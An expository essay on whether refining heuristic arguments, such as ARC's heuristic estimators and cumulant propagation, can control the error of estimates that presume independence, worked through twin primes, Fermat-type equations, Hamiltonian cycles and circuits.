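# Can refining heuristic arguments control the error of estimates that presume independence?

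## Estimating by assuming independence, and what it means to control the error

The presumption of independence is a rule for estimating quantities that are too hard to compute. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the expected (average) value. For events, we multiply their probabilities. We have to revise the estimate if we later notice that X and Y tend to rise together, or that one event excludes the other.

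Mathematicians and physicists have long made estimates by assuming independence, and Terence Tao described the rule in a 2012 blog post as a "basic heuristic" of number theory. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether the practice could be made as exact as proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that wants to estimate how AI systems behave from their internal structure. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount. People refine these estimates by pointing out correlations one after another, but it is not obvious that this ever limits the error.

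### Twin primes

A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that there are infinitely many. We can estimate how many pairs lie below a large number N from the prime number theorem, which implies that a random whole number x up to N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime. The same is true of x + 2. Calculating the chance that both are prime is extremely difficult, but if we presume independence, it is about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs below N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, the twin prime conjecture has a probability of 1.

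The two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. The prime 3 lowers the estimate. If divisibility were independent, x and x + 2 would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, but this happens only when x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3, so the correction factor is 3/4. The same reasoning gives 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying these in order takes the original estimate to 2 times its size, then 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and the product settles near 1.32. The known corrections together therefore raise N/ln²N by about 30 percent, although the first one alone overshoots and leaves the estimate further from the corrected value than it started. According to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, no further correction matters for large N. Counts of actual primes seem to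 agree, but there is no proof.

The first argument applies unchanged to pairs of primes (x, x + 1). It gives about N/ln²N pairs below N, and infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Accounting for a single correlation, the one involving divisibility by 2, changes the estimate from infinitely many pairs to one.

Failures this bad seem to be unusual. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard to guard against bias in their judgments.

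### Heuristic estimators

In this setting, a heuristic argument is reasoning that changes a best guess without proving it. A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of heuristic arguments about it, and returns a best guess. The idea is modeled on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. A verifier leaves open whether the statement is true until it gets a valid proof, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. The estimator doesn't search for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates is limited by the arguments people supply.

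*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. In one example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no arguments, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the true sum. Arguments can also give partial information, such as that one digit lies between 5 and 8.

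The 2022 paper asks six things of an estimator:

- The estimate of a fixed number c is c.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- Estimates respect proofs. Anyone who has a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from going negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An argument irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
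- If the arguments give no reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

The conditions on irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly what counts as irrelevant or as a reason to connect two quantities. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

A useless procedure can meet some of them. Take an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets the estimate 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the true sum is 1. This estimator respects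 proofs but violates linearity. Treating A and B as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product, and these estimates add up to the correct total.

### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano, Neyman and Xu separate two ways in which an estimate like N/ln²N can be wrong. The first is chance, which can make the estimate wrong even if the independence assumption is sound. They give the example of the numbers between 10,000 and 10,100, where the simple argument gives an estimate of about one twin prime pair, but finding none or several would not be surprising. The interval contains four pairs, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With the 30 percent correction, the expected number is about 1.6, and a random process with that average produces four or more about 7 percent of the time, so the excess could be due to chance.

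Defeasibility is the possibility that a further argument overturns the independence assumption itself, as happened with consecutive numbers. The probability that an estimator reports is how often the outcome would occur if certain events were independent, so it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the assumption is false. An estimator can therefore give a probability of 1 to a false statement even when the arithmetic is correct. This is also why Christiano and colleagues say that the estimates need not be calibrated, meaning that things given a probability of 70 percent need not happen 70 percent of the time.

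SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256-bit strings, is a good comparison. If each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bits and the outputs for different inputs are all independent, the probability that some 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. That figure comes entirely from treating the outputs as random. The reason to trust it comes from outside the calculation, since an argument that forced a large revision would be a major development in cryptanalysis. For a less studied problem, a user has no comparable record of research to help judge how far to trust an estimate.

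### A circuit with three inputs

Circuits make it possible to watch the error arise. A boolean circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and combines them through simple gates, and the quantity to estimate is the probability that the output is 1 when the inputs are random. The 2022 paper has a small example with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃. In formulas, let

A = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

B = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

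and let the output be A XOR B, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The simplest estimator treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. Each z is 1 with probability 1/2, so the estimated probability of outputting 1 is 1 − (1/2)(1/2) = 3/4 for each OR gate, 1/2 for the gate z₁ XOR z₃, and 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 for each of A and B. The estimate for the circuit's output is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 1/4, because the circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

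The estimates are correct up to and including A and B, each of which is 1 on three of the eight inputs. The whole error enters at the last gate, where the estimate presumes that A and B are independent. Both are computed from z₁ XOR z₃, so they are both 1 more often than independence predicts, with probability 16/64 (two of the eight inputs) instead of 9/64. The output equals A + B − 2AB, so accounting for this one correlation lowers the estimate by twice the missing 7/64, from 30/64 to the exact value, 16/64.

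With three inputs there are only eight cases, so anyone can check them all. With 256 inputs there are 2²⁵⁶ cases, far too many to list, and we couldn't tell from the numbers alone that 30/64 leaves out a correlation and 16/64 doesn't. Some estimators use quantities called cumulants to track the joint behaviour of every pair of gates, or of chosen larger groups, but they still leave out any correlations they don't track.

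### Controlled and uncontrolled approximations

This kind of estimate lacks what physicists and numerical analysts call control. An approximation is controlled if we can calculate a bound on its error or show that the error shrinks at a known rate. In *Theories Without Models*, Antoniou and Thébault (2023) apply the term to idealizations. They call a simplification controlled when current scientific knowledge can explain why its effect is negligible to the required degree.

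Their example is the exponential function cut off after three terms, eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2. For positive x, the error is at most eˣx³/6 by Taylor's theorem. At x = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.105, and since e^0.1 is below 1.2, the error must be below 0.0002 (it is about 0.00017). At x = 1 the approximation gives 2.5 and the bound, using only the fact that e is less than 3, is 0.5, while the true error is about 0.22. The bound is loose there, but it holds, and we can calculate it without knowing the exact value of e. Anyone who wants a smaller error can add terms and calculate in advance how much each one will lower the bound.

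An uncontrolled approximation has no such bound or rate, but it may be just as accurate. Antoniou and Thébault argue that this is true of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and light, whose predictions come from cutting off series that are not known to converge. The theory is still an unquestioned empirical success. They reserve "uncontrollable" for cases where there is good reason to think that control will never be achieved, not just that it hasn't been achieved yet.

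Mean-field theory is the best-known uncontrolled approximation in physics and the closest relative of the presumption of independence. In the Ising model of a magnet, spins sit on a grid, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they align, by an amount that depends on a constant J. Mean-field theory replaces the average of a product of two spins, ⟨SᵢSⱼ⟩, by the product of their averages, ⟨Sᵢ⟩⟨Sⱼ⟩. Every spin then responds only to the average magnetisation m of its z neighbours, and consistency requires m = tanh(Jzm/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This equation has a non-zero solution only below the temperature zJ/k, so the theory predicts that magnetism begins there. Tong (2017), in *Statistical Field Theory*, thinks "approximation" is too generous a word for replacing the average in this way and would rather call it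 a "guess".

The accuracy of the guess depends on the grid. The teaching notes *Mean Field* compare the predicted transition temperatures with the accepted values, in units of J/k. Mean-field theory predicts 4 on a square grid, where the accepted value is 2.269, and 6 on a cubic grid, where the accepted value is 4.511. On a line, the theory predicts 2, but the real model has no transition at any temperature above zero.

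Refining the theory corrects only some of its errors. According to the lecture notes *Mean-Field Theory of the Ising Model*, including correlations between pairs of spins correctly predicts that the distance over which spins influence each other grows without limit near the transition. The theory remains inconsistent because it still omits correlations among three or more spins, and fluctuations on every scale matter close to the transition. In four or more dimensions, however, plain mean-field theory already gives the correct critical exponents (the powers that describe how quantities such as m change near the transition). Mathematicians have also controlled the error in some settings. For systems of N bodies, *Asymptotic expansion of the mean-field approximation* (Paul and Pulvirenti, 2017) established and estimated an expansion in whole powers of 1/N, so the corrections come in a known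 order of size.

So replacing the average of a product with the product of the averages can be controlled in one setting and badly wrong in another, depending on what people can prove about the correlations it ignores. Heuristic arguments in general have nothing like the powers of x in a Taylor series, which order the terms by size when x is small. People add heuristic arguments in whatever order they happen to notice them, and the next one may change the estimate more than any before it.

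### What a user might want guaranteed

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an AI system's output counts as catastrophic only if three separate conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The example stipulates that the conditions are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. If they instead always occurred together and no one had noticed, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

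The usual alternative to such reasoning is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the computation on randomly drawn inputs and averages the results. Random inputs are representative with high probability, so the average is unlikely to be far off, whatever correlations the computation contains. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling as by far the most common way to estimate a neural network's expected loss, and ARC now tries to match or beat it. Sampling works poorly for rare events. It needs about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while a heuristic argument can sometimes do so in a few steps.

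The error of an estimator that people refine by adding arguments could be "controlled" in several senses, some much weaker than the guarantee a Taylor remainder provides.

| Possible guarantee | What it would let a user conclude |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement: no added argument ever increases the error | The latest estimate is at least as good as every earlier one |
| Convergence: with enough arguments the estimate settles on the true value | More work will eventually pay off, though perhaps not soon |
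| Possible values: a probability, say, always comes out between 0 and 1 | The estimate is not absurd, and the error is no wider than the possible range |
| Errors with no predictable part | The arguments already in hand offer no easy correction |
| A measure of what is left unexplained | There is, or is not, much left for further arguments to find |
| An average-case bound: a proven limit on the mean error over a stated random class | Estimates for problems drawn from that class are usually close |
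| A certified bound: a proven interval around the true value | The answer to this particular problem lies between these two numbers |

Only a certified bound limits the error in the particular case at hand, as a Taylor remainder does. An average-case bound is weaker but still useful. If the mean squared error over some class of problems is 0.0001, then at most one problem in a hundred can have an error of 0.1 or more. The bound doesn't identify which problems have errors that large, and it doesn't apply to problems outside the class.

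## Two worked examples of adding correlations to an estimate

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues work through several estimates one argument at a time. Two are simple enough to follow by hand. Both have cases where we know the true answer, so we can check whether each new argument brings the estimate closer to it.

### Fermat's equation for fourth powers

The first example is an estimate of the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Fermat proved that there is none, so a perfect estimate would be 0. The heuristic argument does not use his proof.

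For a fixed a, any solution with b no larger than a has a⁴ + b⁴ between a⁴ and 2a⁴, a range that contains a⁴ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form a⁴ + b⁴. About 0.19a of them, rounded down, are fourth powers, because the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19. If being a fourth power is independent of having the form a⁴ + b⁴, the expected number of solutions is a⁴ × (a/a⁴) × (0.19a/a⁴), or 0.19/a². Because of the rounding, the estimate is zero up to a = 5 and 1/216, about 0.5 percent, at a = 6. Christiano and colleagues also presume that different values of a are independent, and get a 2.8 percent chance that any solution exists.

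The first revision to the estimate comes from checking the case a = 6. The only fourth power between 6⁴ = 1296 and twice that is 7⁴ = 2401. The difference is 1105, which lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1296 and so isn't a fourth power. This case therefore has no solution, and removing its half a percent from the estimate leaves 2.3 percent.

The second argument is that multiplying a, b and c in a solution by the same whole number gives another solution. Any solution in which a and b share a factor comes from a smaller one in this way, so it is enough to consider pairs with no common factor. These make up 6/π², or about 61 percent, of all pairs, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent.

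The third argument accounts for the uneven spacing of fourth powers. Larger fourth powers are further apart, so the values of a⁴ + b⁴ cluster near the bottom of the range from a⁴ to 2a⁴. The fourth powers c⁴ are also somewhat denser there, which makes a coincidence more likely. To include this effect, we can divide the range into narrow intervals, presume independence only within each interval, and add up the results. As the intervals shrink, the total becomes an integral, which raises the earlier estimate by about 18 percent, from 1.4 percent to 1.7 percent.

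The last argument uses remainders after division by 5. A fourth power leaves remainder 0 if the original number is a multiple of 5, and remainder 1 otherwise. Leaving out the case where a and b are both multiples of 5, there are 24 possible pairs of remainders for a and b, and 5 possible remainders for c, which makes 120 combinations. If a⁴ + b⁴ and c⁴ had unrelated, evenly spread remainders, they would agree in a fifth of these, or 24. They actually agree in 32, because agreement requires exactly one of a and b to be a multiple of 5, which happens in 8 of the pairs, and c can then have any of the four nonzero remainders. The estimate therefore rises by a factor of 32/24 = 4/3, to 2.2 percent.

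The last two arguments are as valid as the first two, yet both move the estimate away from 0. The harm is slight, since the estimate gives "no solution" a probability above 97 percent at every stage. Checking more small cases would also reduce the estimate. If we rule out every a up to A, the basic formula gives about 0.19/A for larger values, so doubling A halves the estimate. Christiano and colleagues say that a modest amount of checking brings the probability of no solution to 99.99 percent. But that rate of decline comes from the same independence assumptions as the estimate, and a further correlation could invalidate it.

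### Cubes, and a conjecture of Euler's

For a³ + b³ = c³, the same reasoning gives about 0.26/a expected solutions for each a. The sum over all a grows without limit, though very slowly. We should expect about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. The estimated probability that a solution exists is therefore 1.

Searching up to a million turns up nothing. If the estimate were sound, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, so it is suspicious but not decisive. Accounting for multiples doesn't help either, because 61 percent of an unlimited number is still unlimited. What changes the answer is an identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

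(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

so any one solution generates an endless chain of much larger ones. On its own, this shows only that solutions are far from independent of each other. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution arises in this way from smaller ones. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

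The density of the cubes is not enough to predict this. Erdos and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, studied random sets of whole numbers that thin out at the same rate as the cubes. They proved that, with probability 1, such a set contains infinitely many solutions of x + y = z, and that the number of solutions up to a given size stays close to its expected value, which grows logarithmically. The heuristic estimate is therefore right for almost every set of this kind, but the cubes are an exception.

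Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. There are about N³ choices of a, b and c up to N, and a number around N⁴ has roughly a 1/N³ chance of being a fourth power, so each doubling of N adds about the same small expected number of solutions. The plain heuristic therefore predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, as it does for cubes. Also as with cubes, searches found no solutions for a long time. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, they had ruled out every d up to 10,000 by 1948 and up to 220,000 by 1967.

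This time the heuristic was right. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988 with d = 20,615,673, and Roger Frye soon found the smallest one:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

A computation by Bernstein shows that only seven solutions have d below 21 million, not counting multiples. There are infinitely many solutions because Elkies's solution corresponds to a point on an elliptic curve, where known points can be combined to give new ones, as Rowland (2004) explains in *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A^4+B^4+C^4=D^4*. The next solution that Rowland derives from it has a 70-digit d.

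Both equations have a rule that produces new solutions from old ones. For cubes, the rule helps prove that there are no solutions, and for Euler's equation it turns one solution into infinitely many. We therefore can't tell which way the estimate should move just from noticing that solutions are strongly related. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubes as unusual and think that when the simple heuristic predicts a very small number of solutions, it is typically right. They give Euler's equation as an example but don't report how often the heuristic succeeds or fails.

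### The total weight of Hamiltonian cycles

The second example starts with a directed graph, a set of n points called vertices joined by one-way edges, each with a numerical weight. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. The goal is to estimate the total weight of all such cycles. There are (n − 1)! of them, or about 10¹⁷ for 20 vertices, and nobody knows an efficient way to add up their weights in general.

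Let W be the average weight of the n(n − 1) possible edges, counting missing edges as 0. If we pick n edges independently at random, the expected product of their weights is Wⁿ. The simplest estimate presumes that the weight of a set of edges has nothing to do with whether they form a Hamiltonian cycle:

S₀ = (n − 1)! Wⁿ

But a cycle must leave every vertex exactly once. If some vertex has no outgoing edges, the true total is zero, which S₀ fails to reflect. We can correct for this by picking one outgoing edge from each vertex instead of n edges from anywhere. If W(u→) is the average weight of the edges out of vertex u, the new estimate is

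S_out = (n − 1)! × the product of W(u→) over all vertices u

A cycle must also enter every vertex exactly once, so averaging over incoming edges in the same way gives a third estimate, S_in. Christiano and colleagues found that S_out does better than S₀ on small random graphs.

S_out is the average true total over all graphs we could make by shuffling the weights among the edges out of each vertex, but it can be far off for any one of these graphs. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues discuss the corresponding estimate for the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. They note that this estimate equals the average permanent over all ways of shuffling the entries within each row.

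S_out and S_in can differ widely, and may even have different signs, so we need a way to combine them. Suppose for now that all weights are positive, and draw n edges at random with probability proportional to weight. Compared with drawing edges at equal rates, this changes the chance of getting exactly one edge out of each vertex by a factor of S_out/S₀. It changes the chance of getting exactly one edge into each vertex by a factor of S_in/S₀. If we presume that these two events are independent, both factors apply, and the combined estimate is

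S₀ × (S_out/S₀) × (S_in/S₀) = S_in × S_out / S₀

The formula in the 2022 paper has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, which appears to be a slip. If every edge weighs 1, then S₀, S_out, S_in and the true total all equal (n − 1)!. The formula gives this value without the extra factor and its square with it. For graphs with negative weights, Christiano and colleagues estimate the cycles with positive and negative products separately and subtract, which can produce a large relative error when the two totals nearly cancel.

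They report that the combined estimate beats both S_in and S_out on many kinds of random graph. But when the weights follow a power law, with a few edges far heavier than the rest, it can do much worse than even S₀. This is because the same edge can come up twice in the random draw, and then the draw can't have exactly one edge out of each vertex or exactly one edge into each vertex. The two events therefore tend to fail together, so multiplying their probabilities counts the effect of repeated edges twice.

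We can correct this by presuming independence only among draws with no repeats, which means dividing the combined estimate by the probability that no edge repeats. (The paper divides in its derivation but then describes this step as multiplying.) We can approximate that probability by multiplying together each edge's chance of coming up at most once, as if these events were independent. For an edge with probability p of coming up on each of n draws, this chance is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Christiano and colleagues found that the resulting estimate is typically much better than S_in or S_out.

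Graphs with three vertices are small enough to check every step, with six edges and two Hamiltonian cycles, 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1. In graph A, both edges out of vertex 1 weigh 4 and the other four weigh 1, so each cycle weighs 4 and the true total is 8. In graph B, the edge from 1 to 2 weighs 100 and the other five weigh 1, so the true total is 100 + 1 = 101. The corrections for repeats below divide the probability of no repeats by its value for equal weights, so that the estimate stays exact when all the weights are equal.

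| Estimate | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | 16 | 10,719 |
| S_in | 12.5 | 101 |
| S_out | 8 | 101 |
| S_in × S_out / S₀ | 6.25 | 0.95 |
| Corrected for repeats, approximate probability | 7.8 | 91 |
| Corrected for repeats, exact probability | 8.6 | 101 |
| True total | 8 | 101 |

In graph A, S_out is exactly right, and taking incoming edges into account introduces an error. Vertices 2 and 3 receive more weight than vertex 1 only because the edges out of vertex 1 are heavy, which S_out already reflects, so the combined estimate counts the same imbalance twice. If we had noticed the incoming edges first, the estimates would have been 16, 12.5 and 6.25, and the error would have fallen at every step. The two arguments lead to the same final estimate in either order, but the second argument reduces the error only if we start with the incoming edges. Calculating the probability of repeats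 exactly also gives a worse answer here than approximating it.

In graph B, S_in and S_out agree with each other and with the truth, but combining them gives an estimate more than 100 times too small. Someone who didn't know the truth might take the agreement between S_in and S_out as confirmation of both. The heavy edge comes up on about 95 percent of draws, so almost every set of three draws repeats it. Correcting exactly for repeats brings the estimate back to 101.

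### Does the last correction predict the next one?

For some calculations, the size of the last correction bounds the error. The terms of the series 1/e = 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − … alternate in sign and shrink after the first two. The running total overshoots and undershoots in turn, so the true value always lies between the last two totals. After the term 1/24, these are 0.333 and 0.375, and 1/e is about 0.368. This works because we know the rule that generates all the later terms.

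The arguments in the Fermat example changed the estimate for fourth powers by factors between about 0.6 and 1.3, but further arguments can change it by more. One uses remainders after division by 16 instead of 5. A fourth power leaves remainder 0 if the original number is even and 1 if it is odd. When a and b aren't both even, a⁴ + b⁴ and c⁴ have the same remainder a third of the time, while evenly spread remainders would match a sixteenth of the time. This raises the estimate by a factor of 16/3, from 2.2 percent to about 12 percent. Remainders after division by 13 and 41 lower it by factors of 4/7 and 2/7, back to about 2 percent. Christiano and colleagues note that these adjustments have no consistent direction.

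Even when corrections share a formula, their product may not converge. For twin primes, the factor for each prime p above 2 differs from 1 by exactly 1/(p − 1)², which shrinks fast enough for the product to converge. For the fourth-power equation, a theorem of André Weil's limits the factor's difference from 1 to about 6/√p. This bound allows a change of more than 90 percent at p = 41 and shrinks too slowly to guarantee that the product converges.

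Even when a family of arguments converges, the convergence is evidence only about arguments of the same type. For cubes, accounting for multiples reduced the expected number of solutions by 39 percent, and the next important argument reduced it to zero. The correction for repeated edges was a factor of about 106 in graph B but less than 1.4 in graph A, because the graphs differed in how unevenly the weight was spread over their edges.

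Suppose someone calculates the weight of one cycle in graph A as 4. The combined estimate of 6.25 implied an average of 3.125 per cycle, so the total rises by 0.875 to 7.125. Calculating the other cycle's weight raises it to 8. Enough arguments like these must give the exact answer, but a graph with 20 vertices would require about 10¹⁷ of them. After the first cycle, we could also infer that the estimate for the other was probably too low, as someone taking random samples would. But Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in estimators that correct only the term that has been calculated and leave the estimates of the others unchanged.

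A theorem about the neglected correlation is more informative than the record of past corrections. *Matrices with prescribed row and column sums* (2010) studies a problem much like combining S_in and S_out, that of counting the matrices with given row and column sums by treating the two requirements as independent. If all the row sums are equal, or all the column sums are, the logarithm of the estimate is asymptotically correct. If both sets of sums are sufficiently far from being uniform and sparse, the estimate is generally poor. We can check these conditions before making the estimate.

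Without such a theorem, we have to judge whether an important argument is still missing. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) argues that when mathematicians assign a probability to an unproved statement, they are referring less to its truth than to whether a reason for it is likely to exist. We can likewise ask whether a reason for a further correction is likely to exist. For SHA-256, past cryptanalysis research gives us reason to expect only tiny corrections, but an estimator that is given only heuristic arguments has no access to that research record.

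## Cumulant propagation, step by step

People had to find a separate idea for each correction to the Fermat and Hamiltonian-cycle estimates. Christiano and colleagues also described a general procedure, cumulant propagation, in which every argument is a list of groups of variables. The estimator tracks how the variables in each group behave together.

The procedure works on arithmetic circuits, which resemble the boolean circuit with three inputs, except that the values are real numbers and each gate adds or multiplies two earlier values. The inputs are independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), and the circuit may also use fixed constants. The output is therefore a polynomial in the inputs, and the goal is to estimate its average.

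### From means to covariances

The simplest version, mean propagation, goes through the circuit in order and keeps one number for each gate, its estimated mean. At a sum gate it adds the two means, which introduces no error. At a product gate it multiplies them, which presumes independence. Christiano and colleagues expect this to do better, typically, than guessing 0 for every circuit, but they say it is hard to define a formal sense in which it does. It already fails on z·z, where it gives 0 × 0 = 0 although the average of z² is 1. (Wu and colleagues use the name "mean propagation" for a version that also tracks the average variance.)

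Covariance propagation also keeps an estimated variance for each gate and covariance for each pair of gates. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the error we make by presuming independence. For A and B in the boolean circuit, it was the missing 7/64. For the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0. The factors have a covariance of 1 because both contain z₂. Covariance propagation adds this to get the correct average, 1.

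The difficulty comes at the next gate. If a later gate uses the product XY together with some other value V, we need the covariance of XY and V. That depends on how all three variables behave together, and the three pairwise covariances don't determine it. Covariance propagation fills the gap by treating X, Y and V as jointly normal, which gives

Cov(XY, V) = Cov(X, V)E[Y] + Cov(Y, V)E[X]

Var(XY) = Var(X)Var(Y) + Cov(X, Y)² + Var(X)E[Y]² + Var(Y)E[X]² + 2Cov(X, Y)E[X]E[Y]

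The main justification for assuming a normal distribution is that it has the maximum entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, so it assumes the least beyond them. Christiano and colleagues add that if the variables are not jointly normal, it isn't clear whether that should raise or lower the estimate.

### Joint cumulants

To go beyond pairs, we need a measure of how a larger group of variables behaves together that leaves out whatever the smaller groups already explain. The joint cumulant, written κ(X₁, …, Xₙ), is such a measure. The partition formula defines it: the average of a product of variables is the sum, over every way of splitting the variables into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants. For one variable this gives κ(X) = E[X]. For two it gives E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y), so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three variables can split in five ways:

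E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

If we know the means and covariances, then κ(X, Y, Z) is the only unknown on the right.

Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three variables are independent and all the means are 0, so every term except the first, E[XYZ], is 0. But XYZ always equals 1, because it is Z², so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. An estimator that used only the means and pairwise covariances would still estimate E[XYZ] as 0.

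If two variables are independent, every cumulant that includes both of them and no other variable is 0, even if it repeats them, as in κ(X, X, Y). For bounded variables, the converse also holds. Cumulants with repeats are needed because two dependent variables can have a covariance of 0. For example, a standard normal z and its square have a covariance of 0, but κ(z, z, z²) = 2. Christiano and colleagues generalize this to n variables, which have "no n-way interactions" if every cumulant that includes all of them and no others is 0. They propose assuming this by default when we know nothing about a group of variables beyond what we know about its smaller subgroups. All cumulants of jointly normal variables above the second order are 0, so treating three variables as jointly normal also assumes that they have no 3-way interactions.

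They argue only that 0 is a better guess than nothing and that there is no obvious way to improve on it, not that it is the right guess in general. Suppose we add to the coin example a fourth variable W that is independent of the coins and has mean 2. The true average of XYZW is 2. If we know only the means and covariances and treat all four variables as jointly normal, we get 0. If we also know κ(X, Y, Z) and set only the four-way cumulant to 0, we get κ(X, Y, Z)κ(W) = 2, which is correct.

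### The rules for each gate

The procedure that the 2022 paper calls Algorithm 1 calculates cumulants gate by gate. At the start, the cumulant of a constant c on its own is c, κ(z, z) is 1 for each input z, and all other cumulants of inputs and constants are 0. For a sum gate A + B and any other variables V₁, …, Vᵣ, the rule is

κ(A + B, V₁, …, Vᵣ) = κ(A, V₁, …, Vᵣ) + κ(B, V₁, …, Vᵣ)

For a product gate AB, we start with κ(A, B, V₁, …, Vᵣ). We then take every way of dividing the V's between A and B, multiply the cumulant of A and its share by the cumulant of B and its share, and add all these products. With a single V, this gives

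κ(AB, V) = κ(A, B, V) + κ(A, V)κ(B) + κ(A)κ(B, V)

The printed pseudocode uses A in both factors of these products where the second should be B.

Both rules are exact, but the first term of the product rule has one more variable than the cumulant on the left. To find a mean we need a covariance, to find that covariance we may need a three-way cumulant, and so on. Order-K propagation tracks every cumulant of up to K variables and approximates by treating any larger one as 0, which is called truncation.

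### Estimating the average of z⁶

The average of z⁶ for a standard normal z is 15. A circuit can calculate z⁶ with three product gates: x = z·z, y = x·x and w = y·x. Running Algorithm 1 on this circuit by hand gives the following values. A dash means the algorithm doesn't track the cumulant at that order and treats it as 0.

| Cumulant | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
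| κ(z, z) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| κ(x), the average of z² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| κ(x, z, z) | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| κ(x, x) | – | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| κ(x, x, z, z) | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| κ(x, x, x) | – | – | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| κ(y), the average of z⁴ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| κ(y, x) | – | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| κ(w), the average of z⁶ | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 15 |

At order 1, the algorithm drops κ(z, z), the variance of the input, so it estimates the average of z² as 0. Every later estimate is then 0 too.

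At order 2, the algorithm gets the average of z² right but drops κ(x, z, z), whose true value is 2. The variance of x depends on this cumulant, so the algorithm estimates it as 0 instead of 2. This error lowers the average of z⁴ from 3 to 1 and removes 4 from the covariance of y and x. The algorithm also drops κ(x, x, x), which removes another 8 from that covariance. These losses of 2, 4 and 8 account for the full difference between the estimate, 1, and the true value, 15.

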